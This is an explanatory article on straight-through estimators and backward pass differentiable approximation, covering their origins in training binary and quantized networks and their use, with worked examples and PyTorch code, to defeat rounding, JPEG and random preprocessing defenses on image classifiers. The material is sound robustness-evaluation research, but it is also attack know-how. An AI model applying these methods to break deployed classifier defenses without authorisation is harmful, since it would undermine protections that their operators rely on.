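# Straight-through estimators and identity backward passes against non-differentiable defenses

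## Why does a gradient attack stall at a step that rounds its input?

A straight-through estimator is a rule for taking derivatives through a computation that contains a hard step, such as rounding. The forward pass applies the step exactly. The backward pass, which computes the derivatives, treats the step as the identity function, as if its output equaled its input. Researchers first used the rule to train neural networks with binary parts. Since 2018 they have also used it to attack image classifiers when a defense puts a non-differentiable step in front of the classifier. In these attacks, the rule is the simplest form of backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). It is needed because an ordinary gradient attack computes derivatives back to the input, and that computation breaks at the non-differentiable step.

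### Adversarial examples and the usual attack

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually very slightly, so that a classifier mislabels it. If the input is a picture, a person would still label it correctly. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces the idea to work on linear spam filters in 2004 and earlier. It dates the use of gradients to find such inputs for neural networks to 2013, when two groups discovered the method independently.

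*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines an altered input x′ as adversarial if the classifier mislabels it and its distance from the original x is at most ε, the perturbation budget. For images, the usual distance is the largest change to any single pixel. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.031 lets the attacker change every pixel by up to about eight of the 256 levels in an ordinary image file.

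Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the classifier still labels correctly under attack. Ideally, it would be measured against the worst perturbation inside the budget, but finding that perturbation is usually intractable, so evaluators run the best attack they have. The figure they report is therefore an upper limit that a better attack could lower.

Most of this literature assumes a white-box setting, in which the attacker knows the network's architecture, its weights and the defense. Few real attackers know that much, but NIST justifies the assumption as a test against the worst case, and Carlini and colleagues appeal to Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. A black-box attacker can at most submit inputs and read the answers.

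What the white-box attacker gains is the gradient. Let L be the loss, a number that grows as the classifier does worse on the true label. Its gradient ∇L lists how fast the loss changes as each pixel changes. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack, climbs the loss in small steps, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write as

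xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ)) )

The sign function reduces each pixel's derivative to a direction, up or down, or to zero where the derivative is zero. The step size α sets how far the pixel moves, and the projection Π moves any pixel that exceeds the budget back to its limit. An attacker repeats this a hundred times, or ten thousand if necessary. When Mądry and colleagues started PGD from many random points around the same image, the runs ended at very similar losses, so they proposed it as the strongest attack that relies on gradients alone. They trained a network on adversarial examples from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small color photographs in ten classes, and it kept 46% accuracy against PGD.

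### A preprocessor in front of the classifier

Training on adversarial examples takes a lot of compute, and a kind of defense that leaves the network unchanged takes less. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) describe this pattern in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. The defender builds a preprocessor g for an already trained classifier f and uses f(g(x)) as the defended classifier.

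Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, tried several preprocessors, including JPEG compression at quality 75 and a reduction of each pixel to 3 bits, which leaves eight brightness levels. Both are meant to remove small variations, including the attacker's. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, argued that ordinary images carry finer shades than a classifier needs, so reducing bit depth should limit the attacker's options without harming the classifier.

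That last condition limits how much g can change an image, because the classifier f learned from ordinary images and does well only on inputs that resemble them. If g changed its input a lot, accuracy on clean images would suffer, and Carlini and colleagues point out that users may not accept any such loss where attacks are rare and do modest harm. So the designer wants g(x) ≈ x, with g changing the image just enough to disrupt the attack.

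### The chain rule at a rounding step

To run PGD on the defended classifier, the attacker needs the gradient of the loss with respect to x, and x now reaches f only through g. The chain rule gives

∇ₓ L(f(g(x))) = J(x)ᵀ · ∇_z L(f(z)), with z = g(x)

The first factor is the transposed Jacobian of g, a table of how fast each output pixel of g changes as each input pixel changes. The second is the gradient for f alone, taken at the preprocessed image g(x). Software computes the product from the output backward, through f first and then through g.

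Rounding with a quantization step Δ, the distance between neighboring levels, applies g(x) = Δ · round(x/Δ) to each pixel separately, so every off-diagonal entry of its Jacobian is zero. Each diagonal entry is the derivative of g, which is zero between jumps because g is constant there. The derivative doesn't exist at the jumps, which lie halfway between levels, but these are isolated points and an attack practically never lands on one. The Jacobian is therefore zero almost everywhere, and so is its product with any gradient of f.

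For example, suppose an image has a single pixel, x = 0.485, and let ε = 0.031. Let g round to the eight levels 0, 1/7, 2/7, …, 1, so Δ is about 0.143. Suppose f gives the wrong label the probability 1/(1 + e^(−20(z−0.5))), so f is right when z is below 0.5 and wrong when z is above it. Let the loss be the negative log of the probability f gives the right label.

The preprocessor rounds 0.485 to 3/7, or about 0.429. At that value, the loss is 0.21 and its slope with respect to the rounded pixel z is about 3.9, so increasing z would increase the loss. But the rounding step has a slope of 0 at 0.485, so the slope of the loss with respect to the original pixel x is 3.9 × 0 = 0. PGD multiplies its step size by the sign of this slope, which is also 0, so the pixel stays at 0.485 no matter how many steps the attack takes.

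Yet there is an adversarial example nearby, at x = 0.505, well inside the budget. There the preprocessor returns 4/7, the loss jumps to 1.64 and f gives the wrong label. Two steps of 0.01 in the right direction would have reached it. The rounding doesn't move the decision boundary, since this classifier mislabels inputs above 0.5 and none below, with or without g.

Starting PGD from a random point inside the budget has limited benefit. With one pixel, about a quarter of random starts land above 0.5 and succeed by luck. In an image with thousands of pixels, a random start pushes some pixels across a jump in the harmful direction and others in the harmless direction, and the attack then stays at that starting point.

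The designer's intuition is partly right, because rounding erases a small change to a pixel that lies far from a jump. But with eight levels, about 44% of pixels lie within 0.031 of a jump if brightness values are spread evenly over the scale. The attacker can push any of those pixels across, and each crossing changes the input of f by 0.143, more than four times the budget. There may or may not be enough crossings in the right directions to fool f on a given image, but PGD with a zero gradient does not search for them.

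This happened with Sabre, a preprocessor defense that Diallo and Patras presented at a leading security conference in 2024 and that Carlini examined in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024). The third release of Sabre's code rounded inputs to eight levels, using the same formula as the one-pixel example. The gradient was zero everywhere, PGD made no progress, and the defense appeared to have 90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, about double what Mądry and colleagues had reached by training. When Carlini disabled the rounding line while searching for perturbations and restored it for the final test, robust accuracy fell to 0%.

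### Masked gradients

In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot and colleagues (2016) named the general phenomenon gradient masking, in which a defense builds a model without useful gradients. Their example is a nearest-neighbor classifier, which has no gradient to compute because it labels an input by the most similar training image. Athalye and colleagues named a narrower case, shattered gradients, which includes the effect of rounding. A shattered gradient is nonexistent or incorrect because the defense contains a non-differentiable or numerically unstable operation.

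A gradient can be incorrect without being zero. The second release of Sabre used a hand-written rounding function that was meant to be differentiable, but Carlini found that a bug made its derivative negative almost everywhere, so an attacker who followed the gradient moved away from the adversarial examples. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) proposes an automatic check that computes the input gradient on a small random sample of inputs and raises a flag if any gradient has zero length or the computation returns an error. This check takes very little compute and would catch plain rounding immediately, but it would miss a nonzero gradient that points the wrong way.

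A stalled attack doesn't show that a defense is robust, because robustness depends on whether any input within the budget fools the classifier, and following a gradient is only one way to search for such an input. Carlini and colleagues point out that masking can defeat an optimization-based attack without shrinking the set of perturbations that fool the classifier. In the one-pixel example, that set is the same with or without the defense.

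A black-box attack that does better than a white-box one is a fairly reliable sign of gradient masking. The white-box attack should do better, since a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can and more. If the white-box attack does worse, the gradient must have been misleading.

The usual black-box method is a transfer attack. The attacker trains a substitute network, uses its gradients to find adversarial examples, and submits them to the target, because examples that fool one network often fool another. Papernot and colleagues compared transfer attacks with white-box attacks, which use the target's own gradient, on a classifier trained on adversarial examples with a budget of 0.15. With an attack budget of 0.3, the white-box attack succeeded 10.12% of the time and the transfer attack 38.54%. Against a second classifier, trained with a budget of 0.3, the same attacks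 succeeded only 0.91% and 1.31% of the time, respectively. When the attack budget rose to 0.4, the white-box attack did better, at 29.56% against 10.30%. They interpreted the first classifier as masking its gradient and the second as truly harder to fool. All these attacks took a single gradient step, so which attack did better is more informative than the exact success rates.

Athalye and colleagues found the same inversion in a defense that feeds the network a discrete code for each pixel. Its designers had reported 80% robust accuracy under their own white-box attack, but only 67% on adversarial examples from another model. *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016) had stated the rule behind this two years earlier: if a defense hides gradients but leaves the model's wrong predictions in place, a transfer attack can get around it.

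When Carlini pointed out that Sabre had not been tested against gradient-free attacks, Diallo and Patras objected that such attacks lay outside their threat model, which covered only white-box attackers. Carlini answered that anyone who can compute a gradient can ignore it and look at the loss. I find no good reply to this in the exchange.

 The point holds whatever the threat model is called, because the white-box attacker's abilities include the black-box attacker's.

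The absence of the symptom is weaker evidence, because some black-box attacks can fail for the same reason as PGD. These attacks estimate a gradient by nudging the input and measuring the change in loss, but a small nudge changes nothing once the input is rounded. In the one-pixel example, moving x from 0.485 to 0.486 leaves the loss at 0.21, so the estimated slope is also zero. A transfer attack avoids this problem, but it depends on how closely the substitute model resembles the target. Neither kind of attack uses the gradient of f at g(x), which is 3.9 in the example. The white-box attacker has already computed this gradient before multiplying it by the Jacobian of g, which is zero.

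## Where did the straight-through estimator come from?

Researchers training neural networks ran into zero derivatives long before anyone attacked a defended classifier. If a unit can output only 0 or 1, or a weight can be only −1 or +1, the derivative of the loss with respect to the parameters being trained is zero almost everywhere.

### Early stand-ins for a hard threshold

*AdaSTE*, by Le, Høier and colleagues, gives a short history of networks with binary weights. In the early 1990s, Grossman and Venkatesh nudged individual units to work out a target output for each layer, then adjusted each layer toward its target. This scaled badly to larger networks. Saad and Marom (1990) avoided the problem by using a differentiable stand-in for the sign function when they computed gradients. By this account, the principle behind BPDA was in use almost thirty years before BPDA was named.

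*Understanding Straight-Through Estimator in Training Activation Quantized Neural Nets* (Yin, Lyu et al., 2019) traces the idea back further, to the perceptron, Rosenblatt's 1957 learning rule for a single artificial neuron. The neuron outputs 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs is positive and 0 otherwise. If we use the squared error ½(output − label)² and treat the derivative of the threshold as 1, the gradient with respect to the weights is (output − label) times the input. This is zero when the output is correct and plus or minus the input when it is wrong. Subtracting a multiple of this gradient from the weights gives the perceptron rule.

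Geoffrey Hinton extended the trick to networks with several layers in lecture 15b of his 2012 online course. According to Le and colleagues, Hinton credited the idea to Alex Krizhevsky. The name "straight-through estimator" dates from 2013.

### The 2013 comparison

In *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*, Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013) wanted to run only part of a network on each input. Small gating units would choose which parts to run, and a gate saves computation only if it outputs exactly zero. Their binary gates were random. A gate with input sum a outputs b = 1 with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−a)), the sigmoid of a, and b = 0 otherwise. Training needs the derivative of the average loss with respect to a, and they compared four ways to get a usable gradient.

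One method estimates the derivative without a backward pass into the gate, by multiplying the observed loss L by (b − p). Bengio and colleagues prove that this product equals the true derivative on average. The method is a special case of REINFORCE, from reinforcement learning. Its estimates are noisy because every gate receives the same L, regardless of how much it contributed to the loss. In their experiment, the gating part needed a learning rate 100 times smaller than the rest of the network.

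Two other methods change the unit so that ordinary derivatives exist. A noisy rectifier outputs max(0, a + noise) and passes a gradient whenever its output is positive. A "stochastic times smooth" unit outputs √p with probability √p and 0 otherwise, so its average output is p. The gradient flows through the smooth factor √p.

The last method is Hinton's, which Bengio and colleagues named the straight-through estimator:

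∂L/∂a ≈ ∂L/∂b

The derivative at the output of the gate is simply copied to its input. To see what this gets wrong, compare it with the exact answer. The average loss is p·L(1) + (1 − p)·L(0), and its derivative with respect to a is

p(1 − p) · [L(1) − L(0)]

The straight-through estimator omits the factor p(1 − p) from the exact formula. It also replaces the difference in L between the gate's two possible outputs with the slope of L at the actual output.

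Bengio and colleagues call the estimator "clearly" biased. They say it has the right sign for a single layer of units, but that this is no longer guaranteed with more hidden layers. They give no proof, and even the single-layer claim needs a condition. The slope of L has the same sign as the difference L(1) − L(0) if L only rises or only falls between 0 and 1, but may not if L dips in between. For example, if L(b) = (b − 0.4)², switching the gate on raises the loss from 0.16 to 0.36, yet the slope at b = 0 is −0.8. If the gate is on only 20% of the time, the estimator would, on average, push it to switch on more often.

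They also tried multiplying the copied gradient by p(1 − p), the derivative of the sigmoid. In theory this is an improvement, since it makes the estimator exact whenever L is linear in b, but they got better results without it. They don't explain why, but one plausible reason is that the factor is never above 1/4 and is close to zero for a confident gate. At p = 0.01, the gate would receive about a hundredth of the gradient.

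The experiment used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The network had 2,000 hidden units, each with its own gate, and a penalty kept each gate on about 10% of the time. With the straight-through estimator, the network misclassified 1.39% of the test digits. The error was 1.87% with noisy rectifiers, 1.89% with the unbiased estimator and 1.96% with the stochastic-times-smooth units. Of the three comparison networks without random gates, the best used ordinary rectifiers and had an error of 1.60%.

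This ranking is weak evidence. MNIST has 10,000 test digits, so the gap between 1.39% and 1.60% is 21 images, and Bengio and colleagues report one figure per method with no spread between runs. The straight-through network's training loss was also about five times that of the noisy rectifier. The network had only one layer of gates, the case where they expected the estimated gradient to have the right sign. Still, a gradient they knew to be wrong had trained a network to a competitive error, and it was very simple to implement.

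### Latent weights and clipping

The estimator found its main use in networks with low-precision weights, which need less memory and cheaper arithmetic. Le and colleagues describe BinaryConnect, which Courbariaux, Bengio and David introduced in 2015, as one of the simplest successful methods. It keeps two versions of every weight. The latent weight θ is an ordinary real number, and the hard weight w = sign(θ) is −1 or +1. The forward pass uses only w. The backward pass computes ∂L/∂w, and the update then applies this gradient to θ:

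θ ← θ − η · ∂L/∂w, then w = sign(θ)

Here η is the learning rate. After training, the hard weights are the finished network and the latent weights have no further use.

Suppose a network has a single weight w, and its output is w times an input of 0.5. The target is −0.5, and the loss is half the squared error. If θ starts at 0.12, then w = +1, the output is 0.5 and the loss is 0.5. The gradient ∂L/∂w is the error times the input, 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. With η = 0.1, the update moves θ from 0.12 to 0.07. The hard weight is still +1, so the output and loss haven't changed, and the next update subtracts 0.05 again. After three updates θ is −0.03, and w flips to −1. The output is now −0.5, and the loss and gradient are zero.

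Without a latent weight, small steps would never flip the weight's sign. Subtracting 0.05 from w = 1 gives 0.95, the sign function turns that back into 1, and the next step starts from 1 again. With a latent weight, small steps add up in the continuous variable before the quantizer can cancel them, which Jeong, Xin and Yin (2025) identify in *Beyond Discreteness* as a key difference from ordinary projected gradient descent.

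The identity approximates the sign function poorly far from zero, where even a large change in the latent weight θ leaves the binary weight w unchanged. If θ drifted to 5, it would take about a hundred steps of 0.05 to bring it back to zero. BinaryConnect therefore clips the latent weights to a fixed range.

Yin and colleagues credit Hubara and colleagues (2016) with a similar remedy in the backward pass for binary activations (the outputs of a network's units). It passes the gradient through unchanged if the input to the sign function is between −1 and 1, and sets the gradient to zero outside that range.

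The straight-through estimator also has a version for units with more than two output levels. A quantized ReLU outputs 0 for negative inputs and rises in steps for positive ones until it reaches its maximum, where it stays. The usual stand-in for it in the backward pass is the clipped ReLU, which has the same overall shape but replaces the steps with a straight ramp. Its derivative is 1 on the ramp and 0 on either side.

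Networks trained this way lose some accuracy, but often not much. On CIFAR-10, Le and colleagues got 91.92% from BinaryConnect with ResNet-18, a common image classifier, against a published 94.84% for the same network with full-precision weights. Their own variant, which passes the gradient only when the step would push θ toward zero, and so toward a flip, reached 94.11%. BinaryConnect lost much more accuracy on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. With VGG-16, another common network, it got 54.61%, against 69.28% for their variant and 71.50% for full precision.

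### What theory says about training

Ordinary gradient descent is guaranteed to reduce a smooth loss if the step is small enough. The straight-through update has no such guarantee because, as Yin and colleagues point out, the direction it follows is generally not the gradient of any function. They call this direction a coarse gradient and ask when following it still reduces the loss.

They analyzed a network with two layers of trainable weights and binary activations between them. The inputs are Gaussian noise, the labels come from a network of the same form with unknown weights, and the training data are unlimited. With the derivative of the ReLU or the clipped ReLU as the stand-in, they proved that the loss falls at every step if the learning rate is small enough and the first-layer weights stay away from zero. Training then converges to a minimum or a saddle point. With the identity, this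 can fail because the coarse gradient doesn't shrink to zero near certain poor local minima, so training can't settle there.

They then trained deeper networks with full-precision weights and quantized activations. The accuracies below, in percent, are for the three stand-ins:

| Data and network | Activation bits | Identity | ReLU | Clipped ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 2 | 98.49 | 99.24 | 99.23 |
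| CIFAR-10, VGG-11 | 2 | 86.58 | 88.69 | 90.92 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-11 | 4 | 90.19 | 92.01 | 92.08 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 2 | 46.52 | 48.05 | 88.39 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 4 | 54.16 | 86.59 | 91.24 |

The identity did worst in every row, and by far the worst results came from ResNet-20, the deepest network. Yin and colleagues also started from the good 4-bit ResNet-20 solutions and continued training with the identity at a tiny learning rate. The training loss rose significantly within 20 epochs (passes through the data). They explain this by their theorem, but the theorem covers poor minima, and their own formula shows that the identity's coarse gradient does vanish at the best solution of the two-layer model. The evidence that the identity can drive a network away from a good solution therefore comes from the experiment.

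These results are a reason for caution about identity backward passes in general, but they come from a setting that doesn't suit them. A quantized ReLU is far from the identity because it maps all negative inputs to zero and caps large ones. ResNet-20 also applies the quantized ReLU in many successive layers, so gradient errors can compound.

Jeong and colleagues later dropped some of these assumptions, replacing unlimited data with a finite sample and making both the weights and the activations binary. For n-dimensional inputs, on the order of n² examples are enough for the average of the weights over training to converge to the true weights, and on the order of n⁴ are enough for the current weights to do so. They still assumed that the inputs are Gaussian and that the labels come from a hidden network with binary weights. In their experiments, the method failed on non-Gaussian data until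 they normalized it.

They also found that when the labels are noisy, the weights repeatedly reach the correct values, leave them and return. Ichikawa, Kashiwamura and Sakata (2025), in *High-Dimensional Learning Dynamics of Quantized Models with Straight-Through Estimator*, describe something similar in a simpler model, a linear regression with quantized weights and inputs. As the number of dimensions grows, the noisy path of training approaches a smooth curve that they can compute. The error typically stays on a plateau, drops sharply and levels off, and how long this takes depends on the quantizer's range. Their analysis assumes Gaussian inputs and uses each example only once, but simulations with 900 dimensions matched it closely.

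The final error suggests that weights don't settle here either. With a small learning rate, quantizing the weights adds an error proportional to Δ²p(1 − p), where p is now how far the ideal weight lies along the gap between two neighboring levels. That expression is the variance of a weight that spends a share p of its time at the upper level and the rest at the lower one. If the ideal weight is a tenth of the way up, the added error is proportional to 0.09Δ², compared with 0.01Δ² for a weight that stayed at the nearer level.

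The newest result, from Ying (2026) in *Stability and Generalization of Straight-Through Estimators for Training Two-Layer Quantized Neural Networks*, is also the most favorable to the identity. It doesn't assume that the inputs are Gaussian or that a hidden network generated the labels. Ying fixes the output layer, starts all the first-layer weights at zero and trains with the hinge loss, which is zero once the network's output favors the right label by a set margin. If the network is wide enough, the identity update is then exactly subgradient descent (gradient descent for functions with kinks) on a convex loss. The coarse gradient is therefore a subgradient of that convex loss, though not of the network's own loss.

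That lets Ying bound the error on new data. If a linear rule separates the classes with margin γ and no input is longer than R, one pass through n examples gives an expected error of at most R²/(γ²n) for an iterate picked at random. With R = 1, γ = 0.1 and n = 10,000, the bound is 1%. However, the zero start makes all the first-layer weight vectors multiples of one vector, so the network classifies exactly as a perceptron would. The result doesn't conflict with the instability that Yin and colleagues found, because they trained both layers from arbitrary starting points.

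None of these theorems covers a deep network trained on real images or text. For those networks, researchers justify the estimator by its results in practice, and they are still trying to replace it. In *JacQuant*, Yi, Vivekraja and colleagues (2026) quantize the weights of language models to 2 bits or fewer. At that precision, many weights lie near a jump in the quantizer or beyond its clipping limit. They replace the identity with a learned factor between 0 and 1 for each group of, for example, 128 weights. To estimate the factor, they add random noise to the weights and measure how far the quantized weights move. The factor stays near 1 where the quantizer responds to changes and falls toward 0 where clipping makes it flat.

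On LLaMA3-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, this raised average accuracy from 55.7% to 56.6% at 2 bits and from 51.9% to 52.4% at 1 bit, compared with 58.5% at full precision. Yi and colleagues call the gains on a model eight times as large "modest but consistent". Away from the clipping limits, their replacement is close to the identity, as is the average of the quantizer over small random shifts.

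### What changes in an attack

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner applied the straight-through estimator to attacks on defended classifiers in 2018. The pixel x corresponds to the latent weight, and the preprocessed pixel g(x) to the hard weight. As in training, small steps add up in x until g(x) jumps. But training keeps the hard weight and discards the latent one, while the attacker submits x itself and the defense applies g.

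The attacker optimizes the input while the weights of f stay fixed. If f is an ordinary network, its gradient at g(x) is exact, and the identity replaces only one factor in the chain rule. Errors therefore don't compound through many layers unless the defender has also quantized the inside of the classifier. Clipping also matters less, because pixel values already lie between 0 and 1 and a rounding preprocessor covers that whole range, without the long flat ends of a quantized ReLU.

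The attacker's task is harder in one respect, because a latent weight can keep moving until it flips, while a pixel can move by at most ε. With coarse rounding, many pixels can't reach a jump, but the identity backward pass still gives them a gradient. These gradients do little harm, because PGD moves all pixels at once and a pixel that never crosses a jump doesn't change the input to f.

Training also has to find a single set of weights that works on data the network hasn't seen, which is why the theorems are about convergence and generalization. An attack on an image needs only one altered copy that fools the classifier. If the attack finds one at step 40 and has moved away from it by step 100, the attacker can still use the copy from step 40. The failure to settle that Jeong and colleagues found in training therefore wouldn't hurt the attack.

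Finally, the attacker can check every candidate exactly by running the real f(g(x)) on it. In training, by contrast, a test set only estimates how well the network will do on new data. A bad backward pass can make an attacker miss an adversarial example that exists, but the attacker can use the forward pass to reject any candidate that doesn't fool the defended classifier.

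## What does the attack replace, and what does it leave unchanged?

BPDA replaces only the Jacobian of the preprocessor g. It leaves the forward pass, the gradient of f, the PGD update and the budget ε unchanged. Athalye and colleagues first describe the attack for a preprocessor whose output resembles its input, then extend it to any layer of a network.

### The special case and the general one

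If g(x) ≈ x, Athalye and colleagues differentiate g as if it were the identity function. Its Jacobian becomes the identity matrix and drops out of the chain rule:

∇ₓ L(f(g(x))) ≈ ∇_z L(f(z)), with z = g(x)

The attacker computes how the preprocessed image should change to raise the loss, then makes that change to the original image. This requires only the outputs of the preprocessor g, so g can be a compiled program whose internals the attacker never accesses.

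A function g can satisfy g(x) ≈ x without having a Jacobian near the identity. Rounding to 256 levels, for example, moves a pixel by at most about 0.002, but its derivative is 0 almost everywhere, whereas the identity's is 1. Athalye and colleagues concede that the approximate gradient is imperfect but say that, averaged over many iterations, it is still useful enough to produce an adversarial example.

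In the general case, the attacker picks a differentiable function h that is similar to g and uses the Jacobian of h:

∇ₓ L(f(g(x))) ≈ J_h(x)ᵀ · ∇_z L(f(z)), with z = g(x)

Setting h(x) = x gives the special case. The general form is needed when g changes the shape of its input. If g encodes each pixel as ten binary digits, f has ten derivatives per pixel, and the identity cannot combine them into one. The attacker therefore has to build an h that also has ten outputs per pixel.

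The hard step can also be a layer inside the network. The software then computes exact derivatives back to the hard layer's output, multiplies by the Jacobian of h at that layer's actual input, and uses exact derivatives again for the earlier layers. Athalye and colleagues require h to be similar to the hard layer but do not define a measure of similarity.

BPDA is also useful for some steps that have derivatives. PixelDefend, a 2018 defense, uses a generative model of images to change its input, pixel by pixel, into a similar but more probable image. One could differentiate through the whole procedure, but it amounts to an extremely deep network, in which gradients tend to vanish. Athalye and colleagues therefore used BPDA for this step too.

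### The attack, step by step

Here is one run of the attack with PGD, on an image x with true label y:

1. Set x₀ to x, or to a random point within the budget.
2. Run the real preprocessor to get z = g(xₜ), and the real classifier to get f(z).
3. If f(z) gives a label other than y, save xₜ as a success.
4. Compute v = ∇_z L(f(z)), the exact gradient of the classifier's loss at z.
5. Compute u = J_h(xₜ)ᵀ · v. With the identity, u = v.
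6. Set xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(u)) and go back to step 2.

The attack differs from ordinary PGD on the defended classifier only in step 5, where ordinary PGD would use the Jacobian of g. The attacker submits the saved xₜ rather than z because z may lie outside the budget. Rounding to eight levels can move a pixel by up to 0.071, more than twice a budget of 0.031.

There are two equivalent ways to program the identity version. The first evaluates the classifier's gradient at g(x). In PyTorch, a widely used library for neural networks, it takes three lines:

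```
z = g(x).detach().requires_grad_()
loss(f(z), y).backward()
u = z.grad
```

The `detach` command keeps the numbers in g(x) and discards the record of how the program computed them. The backward pass therefore runs through f and ends at z.

The second way keeps x as the variable and replaces g(x) with

z = x + stop_gradient(g(x) − x)

The function stop_gradient, which PyTorch calls `detach`, returns its input unchanged but has a derivative of zero. On the forward pass, the two copies of x cancel and z equals g(x). On the backward pass, the second term counts as a constant, so the derivative of z with respect to x is 1. The gradient at x is therefore the gradient of f's loss at g(x), as in the first version.

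The same line handles the general case if h(x) takes the place of x:

z = h(x) + stop_gradient(g(x) − h(x))

This expression has the value of g and the derivative of h. The order of the terms matters, because g(x) + stop_gradient(x − g(x)) has the value of x and the derivative of g, which is the reverse of what the attack needs.

The second form is usually more convenient because attack libraries are built to differentiate a model from output to input, and it works for a hard step anywhere in the network. However, rounding can make x + (g(x) − x) differ from g(x) in the last digits. This will rarely affect a network's output, but it might affect a later component with a sharp threshold, so it is safer to run the final check on the original defense.

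Ding, Wang and Jin (2019), in *advertorch v0.1*, describe a PyTorch toolbox with a ready-made wrapper for BPDA. The user gives it the defense and either a function h, which the library differentiates, or a hand-written rule for the backward pass. The identity version is a single line:

```
BPDAWrapper(defense, forwardsub=lambda x: x)
```

The advertorch tutorial *Attack, Defense, and BPDA* uses a single identity as the backward pass for three preprocessors applied in sequence: JPEG compression at quality 10, a reduction to 5 bits per pixel, and a 3×3 median filter. The tutorial attacks only five handwritten digits, so it shows how to write the attack but isn't evidence of how well the attack works.

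### An example with two pixels

Suppose an image has two pixels, and g rounds each of them to the nearest of four levels: 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The classifier computes a score from the rounded pixels,

s(z) = z₂ − z₁ − 0.2

and gives the right label while the score is positive. The clean image is x = (0.485, 0.55), the step size is 0.01 and the budget is 0.03. The attacker's loss is −s.

The preprocessor turns the clean image into (1/3, 2/3), which scores 0.133, so the label is correct. As in the one-pixel example, the true gradient is zero, so ordinary PGD never moves.

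With the identity backward pass, the attacker uses the gradient of s at g(x), which is (−1, 1). To lower the score, PGD raises the first pixel and lowers the second. The last column gives the score of x without any rounding:

| Step | x | g(x) | s(g(x)) | s(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.485, 0.55) | (1/3, 2/3) | 0.133 | −0.135 |
| 1 | (0.495, 0.54) | (1/3, 2/3) | 0.133 | −0.155 |
| 2 | (0.505, 0.53) | (2/3, 2/3) | −0.2 | −0.175 |

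The first step changes both pixels, but neither crosses a jump, so the score stays the same. The second step takes the first pixel over the jump at 0.5, the score falls to −0.2, and the defended classifier gives the wrong label. Each pixel has moved by 0.02. The second pixel would have to drop below 0.5 to change the score, which the budget doesn't allow.

An attacker who watched only the first step would see a nonzero gradient but no change in the loss, and might conclude that the gradient was useless. The attack needs enough steps to reach a point where the loss jumps.

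Athalye and colleagues report that BPDA often takes more iterations than an attack with a true gradient. Another reason they give for this is that no single step is exactly correct. The advertorch tutorial uses 40 steps of 0.01 against the undefended digit classifier and 1,000 steps of 0.005 against the defended one, with a budget of 0.15 for both. The tutorial includes no test of whether fewer steps would be enough. Athalye and colleagues argue that making an attack take ten times as long doesn't make a defense more robust.

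### Why the forward pass has to stay exact

Removing g altogether during the attack, which amounts to using the identity on both passes, can make the attack fail. The last column of the table shows that without rounding, the clean image already has a score of −0.135. An attack that stops at the first success would therefore stop before its first step and return the clean image, which the defended classifier labels correctly.

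Leaving out the rounding can also make a successful attack look like a failure. At (0.505, 0.83), the score without rounding is 0.125, so the attacker would discard the point. But g rounds it to (2/3, 2/3), and the defended classifier misclassifies it.

Using the identity on the forward pass causes a further problem in a real network. This example hides it because the gradient of s is the same everywhere, while a neural network's gradient varies from point to point. The attacker computes the gradient at x, an image that f never receives. The procedure is then an ordinary attack on the undefended classifier, which preprocessors are designed to stop, and the attacker can only hope that the perturbation survives g.

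Athalye and colleagues found that the exact forward pass was often necessary. When they used h on both passes, the attack was completely ineffective against PixelDefend and many times less effective against thermometer encoding, a defense that gives the network a binary code for each pixel. They give no figures for either comparison.

Carlini's attack on Sabre is one exception, since it succeeded without the rounding step in its search. In the two-pixel example, an attack without early stopping would continue to the edge of the budget, at (0.515, 0.52), and succeed, because g maps that point to (2/3, 2/3) as well. A large enough perturbation can thus move an image across the jumps even if the search doesn't account for them. But if such an attack fails, that is poor evidence of robustness, because the search never tested its candidates on the real defense.

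### When the preprocessor is random

Some defenses transform the image differently each time. Athalye and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the distribution of these transformations but can't know which one the defense will draw. A perturbation tuned to one transformation may fail on the next.

Expectation over transformation (EOT) raises the average loss over the transformations that could be drawn. If the transformations are differentiable, the gradient of this average is the average of the gradients, so at each step the attacker draws a few transformations, computes a gradient for each and averages them.

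EOT alone doesn't help against a random defense that also rounds. Each draw then has a gradient of zero, and so does the average of the draws, even if the average loss really does rise or fall with x. The attacker has to apply BPDA within each draw. With k draws g₁, …, gₖ, and a stand-in hᵢ for each, steps 4 and 5 of the attack become

u = (1/k) · Σᵢ J_hᵢ(x)ᵀ · ∇_z L(f(z)), with z = gᵢ(x)

PGD then takes the sign of u as before. Each step takes about k times as much computation. If a sampled transformation moves the image, its substitute must move it in the same way. For example, if gᵢ shifts the image ten pixels to the left and then compresses it, the attacker can differentiate the shift exactly and use the identity only for the compression. Using the identity for both would assign each derivative to a pixel ten places from the correct one.

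The five input transformations that Guo and colleagues proposed call for different mixtures of the two techniques:

| Transformation | Random? | Usable derivative? | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cropping and rescaling | yes | yes | EOT |
| Bit-depth reduction | no | no | BPDA with the identity |
| JPEG compression | no | no | BPDA with the identity |
| Dropping random pixels and smoothly restoring them | yes | no | EOT and BPDA |
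| Rebuilding the image from patches of clean images | yes | no | EOT and BPDA |

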